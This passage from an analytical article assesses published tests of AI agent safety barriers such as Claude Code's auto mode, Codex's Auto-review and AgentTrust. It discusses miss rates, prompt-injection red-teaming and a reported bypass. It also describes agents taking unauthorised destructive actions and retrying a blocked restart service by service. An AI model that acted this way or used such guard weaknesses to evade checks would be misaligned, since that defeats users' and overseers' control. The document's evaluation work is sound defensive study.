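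The two results are therefore compatible, and Ji and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. Neither is auto mode's overall miss rate. Ji and colleagues' figure is a better guide for someone who gives an agent vague instructions about shared systems than for someone whose agent mostly edits and tests code in one project. When Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code's guard on actions outside the user's authorisation, it missed 10 of 24 such actions, a rate between the other two.

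The guard missed 94% of dangerous actions when the request named a single target and 78% when it covered a wide range. The guard may be treating narrow commands as routine, such as one that cancels a single job, even if the job belongs to someone else. However, the mix of tasks differed between the two groups of actions, and the trend was weaker within individual tasks. The guard was also stricter on production systems, where misses fell from 88% to 75% and false alarms rose from 9% to 35%. Some of those false alarms are repeats, because the agent often responded to a blocked restart by retrying the services one at a time.

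Ji and colleagues also ran the same 128 requests with every permission check turned off. The agent finished 38 of them safely without the barrier and 42 with it. The whole gain came from service restarts, where safe completions rose from 14 to 19, while the file-deletion tasks lost one. They ran each request once in each setting, so a difference of four could easily be chance.

### Who labelled the actions

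Claude Opus classified each of the 253 actions as dangerous or not, so the same company built the agent, the guard and the judge. The judge had the list of permitted targets, which left less room for interpretation than in most model-graded tests. A person then independently labelled a sample of 50 actions and agreed with the judge on 44.

Labelling errors cannot explain the high miss rate. According to Ji and colleagues, reversing the six disputed labels would lower it only from 81.0% to 79.6%, but that check is too weak because it corrects only the sample. At the same rate of disagreement, a person would dispute about 30 of the full 253 labels. In the worst case for the study, all 30 would be harmless actions that the judge had counted as misses, and the miss rate would still be 85 of 112, or 76%. Any leniency by the judge towards a guard from its own model family would have hidden misses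 and made the measured rate too low.

The specification is more open to question. In a quarter of the requests, the user asks for "the stale jobs" or an equivalent, rather than "my stale jobs", but the list permits only the user's own. A guard could not have inferred that rule from the request, which was also true of the file-deletion task that Yang and colleagues used. But the miss rate was lowest for these requests, so they did not produce the high total either.

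### Harm that the command does not show

*Shall We Approve?* tested auto mode on harm caused by the code a command runs. The researchers, at Singapore Management University, used 682 existing tasks and built 102 more, in which the user asks the agent to run a script or program that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the existing tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. In the new tasks, it occurred in 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval step.

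The guard ran on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the agent on GLM-5.3-Flash, so these are not results for the product Anthropic sells. The runs without approval also used a different program around the agent, so even the small improvement may not come from the guard.

In a second, cleaner comparison, the researchers kept Claude Code and both models but replaced auto mode's guard with their own, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and reads a report of its effects. Harm on the 102 tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The cause of the improvement is clear, since the new guard judged each command by its effects. However, the size of the improvement doesn't show how much the guard would help in everyday use, because the researchers also built the tasks and chose ones that need exactly this information.

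Anthropic has moved some way in this direction. By August, it was giving the guard the state of the repository before any command that could discard unsaved work, and the result of a check on whether an upload's destination was public or private. Ji and colleagues tested the guard as it was in April 2026, so because of such changes, repeating their study now could give a different result.

### Attacks that Anthropic had not seen

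Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, presents new evidence, some of it from outside the company. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had got past the guard, and Anthropic strengthened the guard. Apollo then tested the new version on a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic had never received.

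On the held-out attacks, the new guard caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic does not give a separate miss rate for the held-out attacks, but if the old guard also missed 12% of those, the new one would miss roughly 8% (half of the 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%). That is close to the combined 7%, so the improvement does not seem to depend on Anthropic having seen the attacks.

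A guard can also miss fewer attacks by blocking more of everything, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the strengthened version. It reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, contained a block, and calls this evidence that the guard is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But a count of blocks cannot show this, because it includes any legitimate actions that were blocked by mistake. Anthropic also does not state the number of attacks, so nobody can calculate a confidence interval for the 7% miss rate. It warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted and that the 7% is not a miss rate for real traffic.

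Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms that Anthropic implemented the recommendations but reports no rates. It lists questions that the exercise left open for anyone building such a guard, including what it means for a user to authorise an action during a task that runs for hours or days. That problem is behind many of the misses in the other tests.

### No successes in 720 attempts

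Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. The evaluators used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5.

The 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.4% if all 720 attempts on a model were independent, and 4.1% if only the 72 scenarios were. Combining the three models' results would not lower the bound much, since all three faced the same 72 scenarios.

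Both bounds apply only to attacks like these. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not included in the test. The attacks did not adapt to the newer models or to auto mode, so the test was static for both. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way past auto mode. A clean result on 72 scenarios does not rule out such a bypass.

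The result is even less informative about the barrier itself. With all permission checks off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. At that rate, even with a barrier that did nothing, there would be about a 14% chance that another 2,160 independent attempts would all fail. Anthropic presents the comparison as illustrating the power of layered defence, but nearly all of the protection came from the models. Running the same attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, with and without auto mode, would have been a much better test of what the barrier adds.

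### Tests in which the barrier had more to stop

Anthropic has run a more informative test of its own. The system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that accompanies the model, describes 129 scenarios in which an agent using a web browser encounters an attack by a professional tester. Each scenario allows ten attempts. Some of the models were easy to attack without protection, so there were successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

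| Test | Agent's model | Attack success, barrier off | Attack success, barrier on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, auto mode | Latest Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
| Anthropic's browser test, auto mode | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Anthropic's browser test, auto mode | Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Anthropic's browser test, auto mode | Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Trajectory Labs, Codex's Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

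Successful prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.8 fell from about 406 of 1,290 attempts without auto mode to one with it. The model was the same in both settings, so its own resistance cannot explain the drop. This is the best published evidence that auto mode stops prompt injections, but it comes from a developer testing its own product.

The test has other limits. The agents ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for general office work, rather than in Claude Code. "Auto mode" here means the probe and the guard together, so the test does not measure the guard's contribution separately. Cowork always uses the probe, even when auto mode is off, but the runs with the barrier off had no probe. A user who switches auto mode on would therefore gain less than the table suggests. The testers refined their attacks against the models, but Anthropic does not report whether they also adapted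 the attacks to auto mode.

For coding, the system card gives results only for the probe. An automated adaptive attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and the probe reduced its success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%. At least one attempt succeeded in 15 of the 40 scenarios with the probe, compared with 23 without it. Subtracting the probe's effect here from the browser results would not give the guard's contribution, because the tasks and attackers were different.

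### The comparison with Codex

The last row of the table comes from the same Trajectory Labs evaluation. Of 720 attempts, 42 succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex with OpenAI's guard model on, while none succeeded against the Claude models with auto mode. Anthropic points out that its models did better without a barrier than OpenAI's model did with one.

The comparison therefore reveals little about the barriers. Codex's barrier reduced successful attacks by about two thirds, from 137 to 42, whereas at most a few attacks would have succeeded without auto mode. These figures could support the conclusion that the Claude models resisted the attacks better, but not that auto mode is the better barrier.

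Several details of the set-up were fair to OpenAI. Both products used the same browser connection, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting while the Claude models ran at "high". Neither product had the protections that its developer builds into its own browser extension, so Anthropic advises readers to treat the results as a measurement of the models. The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, and it is harder to tell which side this helped. They might transfer more easily to other Claude models, or Anthropic might already have trained its newer models to resist attacks that worked on the older one.

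Anthropic paid for the evaluation and published it in an announcement of its own product. It disclosed in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could change the result. The 5.83% figure applies to Codex version 0.144.5 in July 2026. It is consistent with OpenAI's figure of 99.3% of synthetic injections denied, because OpenAI's figure measures the guard alone rather than the whole system.

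### Human approval as the comparison

Anthropic argues that auto mode should be compared with what people do when Claude Code asks them for permission. By August, users were approving 97% of these prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported in March, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

If 99% of permission prompts concern harmless commands, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what the testers thought was a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then ran auto mode on the same commands. It published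 enough totals to calculate the full comparison.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Auto mode alone blocked 800 commands and the testers alone blocked 6, a difference too lopsided to be due to chance. Having these testers review the commands auto mode allowed would have helped little, because they caught only 6 of its 116 misses. This would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%.

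It is less certain whether developers would do as badly on their own projects. The testers worked in an environment made for the study, where mistakes had no consequences for them. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Fatigue explains only part of the result. The testers blocked about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, but only about 17% early in a session, so most of them were approving commands without much scrutiny from the start.

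The 89% is also uncertain, because Anthropic does not report how many different commands the study used or who wrote them. If there were only ten, each shown to about 105 people, the result would rest on ten cases instead of 1,053, and a guard that always blocked nine and missed one would score about 90%. If Anthropic wrote the commands, they may resemble the ones its block rules describe. "Clearly dangerous" commands are also easier to catch than the ambiguous ones in Ji and colleagues' test, where the same kind of barrier missed most of what it should have stopped.

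Anthropic's other evidence comes from real sessions in May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the severity of the harm in each session and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode. People who work on production systems may prefer to approve actions themselves, and mistakes there would be more severe under any barrier. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions or the share of each mode's sessions that were flagged.

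In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a software developer who has long written about prompt injection, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve a constant stream of actions. He also points out that the guard let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and asks for more independent confirmation of the injection results. Both points are fair, because a barrier can be much better than a tired person and still miss too many dangerous commands for some uses.

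Auto mode also changes how much an agent does. It is partly meant to let agents work for longer without interruption, which gives them more chances to take a dangerous action. At the study's rates, a person misses 86.4% of dangerous commands and auto mode misses 11.0%, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands for the same number to get through. That margin is wide for a typical user but would shrink quickly for a more attentive one. If a person catches 80% of dangerous commands, auto mode loses its advantage once the agent attempts about 1.8 times as many.

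Anthropic similarly described auto mode in March as a substantial improvement for people who had been running Claude Code with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who approve every action carefully. In August, it repeated that the guard does not eliminate risk, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The paid testers' results do not show how well careful reviewers would do, because the study measured habitual approval rather than careful review.

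## How can an outsider judge a published claim?

Enough teams have tested auto mode that a reader can compare their results. But for most barriers, the only evidence is a document from the developer, and the reader cannot examine the barrier or the test cases. The reader can still work out who controlled each part of the test and how much the result would establish if every figure were correct.

### The parts of independence

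A test can be independent in some respects but not others. An outside company may run cases that the developer wrote, or an academic team may write its own cases but need the developer's permission to publish. Asking who controlled each part of the test is therefore more useful than asking whether it was independent.

| Part of the test | What can go wrong if the developer controls it |
|---|---|
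| Choice of cases | The test leaves out hazards that the developer overlooked |
| Labels | Dangerous actions that the developer thinks harmless count as correct approvals |
| Held-out set | The developer can tune the barrier to it |
| Payment | The tester may avoid conclusions that could cost them the next contract |
| Access | The tester cannot look where the problems are |
| Publication | Readers see only the favourable results |

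Anyone who controls the cases, labels or held-out set can change the measured miss rate. Control over payment, access or publication can mislead readers just as badly, because it affects which measurements take place and which of them readers see. Suppose a barrier misses 5% of dangerous actions and a developer commissions a test with 100 of them. The test has about a 4% chance of finding at most one miss. If the developer commissions ten such tests and publishes only the best result, the chance that the published result shows at most one miss rises to 31%, even if every tester was competent and honest.

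A held-out set of attacks is useful only until the developer learns from it. Apollo Research held back some attacks when it tested Anthropic's auto mode. If Anthropic later received those attacks and used them to make repairs, a test of the next version would need new ones.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside evaluators would work inside the companies. These evaluators mostly examine models and how the companies train and monitor them, not the barriers in products such as Claude Code. But the evaluators' terms are public in unusual detail, so a reader can check several aspects of their independence.

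Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI models. Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that the six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models).

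The table compares three of these arrangements. The details for OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
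| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether anyone would be able to tell | OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require cuts in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI can request cuts of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request cuts of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
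| What the evaluator can disclose about cuts | Whether it considers them justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR has already published one assessment that shows how much redactions can matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews to study how much AI speeds up the company's research. For this study, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a broader right than the October terms gave it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative,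 on the grounds that it could help other developers.

METR lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR still disagreed with Anthropic in public, despite the company's right to make cuts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

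Trust in METR is itself in dispute. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Such ties matter more when the developer has removed the evidence that others would need to check the tester's conclusions, because readers then have only the tester's judgment to rely on.

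OpenAI's terms are narrower, and Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

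Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an employee mentioned that a safeguard had been off for a week, Apollo would need a record of the outage or OpenAI's confirmation. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers at least know that a gap exists.

Transluce will report which access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused. This is good practice for any test, because it lets readers tell whether the tester never asked for the barrier's configuration or the developer refused to provide it. Transluce's complete findings, including those on internal-only models, will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see the findings that are not made public.

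The other two agreements involve very different kinds of "embedded" work. METR can set its own priorities, within agreed limits on access, when it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring, the part of the programme closest to a test of a runtime barrier. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's arrangement to contract work. It may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders less evidence.

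A developer can also affect a report by delaying it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. A short delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit. But the report should give results from both before and after the repair, so that readers can learn how well the barrier worked while people were relying on it.

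A report can also state that redactions made little difference to its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether the redactions were trivial or removed the main evidence.

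METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot either. Anthropic does pay another of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure on an evaluator, but the evaluator still needs the company's permission to come back.

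### Certificates and attested runs

A certificate lets readers rely on an auditor's judgment, so they need to know what the auditor examined. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility and reviews risks. A company could meet those requirements and still have a barrier with a high miss rate.

Common Criteria, a long-established scheme for security products, comes closer to testing a barrier. A licensed laboratory evaluates one version of a product against a document called a security target. The vendor normally writes this document, but may have to follow a published template for that type of product. Although the laboratory is independent, the certificate does not cover any danger the vendor leaves out of the target. Neither scheme produces a miss rate.

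Hardware attestation lets outsiders verify a test score when the developer will not release the guard model and the tester will not release the test cases. They load both, along with the scoring program, into a protected area of a processor that neither of them can read. The processor computes a hash of what it loaded, then signs the hash and the score with a key that never leaves the chip. Anyone who trusts the chip and its manufacturer can confirm that this guard got this score on these cases. If the tester published a hash of the cases beforehand, readers can also confirm that nobody replaced them.

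The signature does not improve the test cases. A developer could obtain a valid signature for a perfect score on cases generated from the barrier's own rules, or run several attested tests and publish only the best result. Customers also cannot tell whether the product they use contains the barrier the tester examined unless that product produces a matching signature.

### A test that anyone can rerun

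A test can be reproducible without being independent. When a developer publishes the barrier, the cases and the scoring code, anyone can rerun the test and compare the results. This can expose arithmetic errors, invented figures and undisclosed settings. But a circular test gives the same misleading score no matter who runs it.

Rerunning a published test can reproduce a score that does not apply to the barrier in normal use. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an open-source barrier that compares each proposed tool call with a list of rules. The test command supplied with it loads four extra rules that are not used in normal operation. These recognise invented web addresses, such as "evil.com", that appear in the test scenarios. Anyone who runs that command should get the published accuracy of 97.0%, but the barrier that people would install scores 95.0%. Yang, an independent researcher,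 explains this and uses the lower figure as the headline. Without that explanation, someone who reproduced the 97.0% could have mistaken it for the accuracy of the installed barrier.

Independence can also make a test harder to reproduce, because a tester who hides the cases from the developer usually has to hide them from everyone else too. One compromise is to publish each set of cases once a new one has replaced it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Publishing a suite also lets outsiders correct its labels and add hazards that its author overlooked, so a circular test can become the starting point for an independent one.

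### Questions for a reader with only the document

The answers to the first questions below can make the later ones unnecessary. For example, if a test covers a danger the reader does not face, the number of cases hardly matters.

1. Which danger does the claim cover? A high score against stolen passwords is no evidence about deleted files.
2. Which version and settings did the testers use, and are they the ones the reader would use?
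3. Who wrote the cases, and had they seen the barrier's rules?
4. What decided the right outcome: the state of the machine, a person, a language model or the barrier's own log?
5. How many distinct dangerous scenarios were there, without harmless cases and repeated runs?
6. What happened with the barrier off, or with a much simpler barrier in its place?
7. Did the attacker adapt to the barrier, and with how many attempts?
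8. How many harmless actions did the barrier block?
9. What did the developer change after seeing failures, and does the score come from before or after those changes?

When the document leaves out a detail, the safest assumption is the less favourable one, such as that the developer wrote the test cases or that the attacks were static. A developer with a better answer has a strong reason to publish it.

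### The questions applied to AgentTrust

AgentTrust's two headline results are 95.0% accuracy on 300 scenarios and 96.7% on another 630 that Yang calls independent. Yang designed the barrier mainly to stop disguised dangerous commands and accidental harm by overeager agents. It can allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or send it for review. Both results are for version 0.5.0 with its 170 normal rules and without its optional language model.

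The barrier also has a component that looks for dangerous sequences of actions, such as reading a secret and then sending it out. Every test scenario contains only one action, and switching this component off did not change the results. Yang acknowledges that the tests cannot show whether the component works.

Yang wrote the 300 scenarios, labelled them with a written rubric and used them to develop the rules. An early version with 22 rules scored 44.3% on them. Adding 46 rules raised the score to 94.0%, and 18 more raised it to 97.7%. A further 84 rules brought no improvement. Those rules may be unnecessary, but they more likely cover actions missing from the scenarios. Either way, the 95.0% mainly shows that the rules do what Yang intended.

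The 630 scenarios are better evidence, because Yang constructed them after freezing the rules for version 0.4.0. They are "independent" only in the sense of being separate from the rules, since Yang wrote both. When a scenario exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. The score therefore reflects the barrier after these additions, and Yang avoids calling it a zero-shot result, which would require cases that had no influence on the barrier. The paper reports 170 rules for both version 0.4.0 and the tested version, so the count does not show how many rules Yang added.

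In both sets, Yang's label for each action is treated as the correct answer, so the rules and the labels may contain the same mistakes. The commands were never run, so nobody checked what they would have done to a machine. The paper recommends that outsiders label a sample and predicts good agreement, but does not measure it.

Yang reports error rates as well as accuracy, and the percentages are precise enough for a reader to calculate the underlying counts. The ranges below are 95% Wilson intervals.

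| | 300 scenarios | 630 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 285 of 300: 95.0% (91.9–96.9%) | 601 of 630: 95.4% (93.5–96.8%) |
| Misses | 7 of 129: 5.4% (2.7–10.8%) | 22 of 344: 6.4% (4.3–9.5%) |
| False alarms | 3 of 133: 2.3% (0.8–6.4%) | 4 of 188: 2.1% (0.8–5.3%) |

Here a miss is an action labelled "block" that the barrier allowed, with or without a warning. A false alarm is a harmless action that the barrier did not simply allow, so some false alarms may have been only warnings. Neither rate includes the actions labelled "warn" (38 in the first set and 98 in the second).

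The paper reports two accuracy figures for the 630 scenarios, 96.7% and 95.4%, and this table uses the second. The headline figure of 96.7% (interval 95.0% to 97.8%) corresponds to 609 correct verdicts and 21 errors of any kind. But the paper's miss rate of 6.4% means 22 misses alone, so the headline accuracy and the miss rate cannot describe the same set of verdicts. The 95.4% figure is safer to use because it appears beside the miss rate and is consistent with it.

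Accuracy figures also obscure the paper's most important comparison. Yang tested DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, on the same scenarios, both on its own with a short prompt and combined with AgentTrust's rules.

| On the 630 scenarios | Accuracy | Misses (of 344) | False alarms (of 188) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust, rules only | 95.4% | 22 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 85.1% | 6 | 6 |
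| AgentTrust with DeepSeek-V3 | 90.5% | 1 | 9 |

The paper's text puts AgentTrust ahead on every measure, including misses, but its figures show that AgentTrust missed almost four times as many dangerous actions as DeepSeek-V3. Even if the two had no misses in common, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The test also favoured AgentTrust, because Yang had added rules for some of the scenarios.

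The combined barrier missed only one dangerous action, yet its accuracy was almost five points lower than that of the rules alone. It raised only five more false alarms, which explains little of the drop. Most of the additional errors must be actions labelled "warn" that it classified differently, or dangerous actions that it sent for review instead of blocking. Each of these lowers accuracy as much as a dangerous action that goes ahead. Yang writes that in such cases "the headline accuracy number hides the operational truth", and recommends the combination where missing a dangerous action would have serious consequences.

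The mix of cases matters too, because more than half of the 630 actions are dangerous. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous in real use and both error rates stayed the same, then in every 10,000 actions AgentTrust would stop about nine dangerous ones and raise about 213 false alarms.

Yang sent the actions straight to the barrier, so without it all 344 dangerous ones would have gone ahead. A simple list of 50 forbidden patterns is a more useful comparison, and it missed 85.2% of the dangerous actions. AgentTrust is much better than such a list. But because no agent took part, the test does not show whether an agent would find another way after a refusal, or how many tasks it would still complete.

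The attacks were static. One batch contains 30 commands designed to get past simple pattern matching, and AgentTrust handled all 30 correctly after the repairs. The batch is a good regression test, but an attacker can read the published rules and look for commands they do not cover.

Readers can see almost all of these weaknesses because Yang disclosed them or published the figures that reveal them. Another developer could have reported 97.0% and 96.7%, called the second set held-out and left out the error rates. That document would have looked stronger but contained less evidence, so readers should not penalise developers for disclosing weaknesses.

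The evidence supports only a narrow claim about AgentTrust 0.5.0. Yang constructed 630 single actions and added rules for some that AgentTrust first missed. Version 0.5.0 then let through 22 (6.4%) of the 344 actions labelled dangerous and raised false alarms on 4 of the 188 labelled harmless. It missed far fewer dangerous actions than a short list of forbidden patterns, but more than a general-purpose language model. Its miss rate on actions not used in its development is unknown and probably higher than 6.4%.
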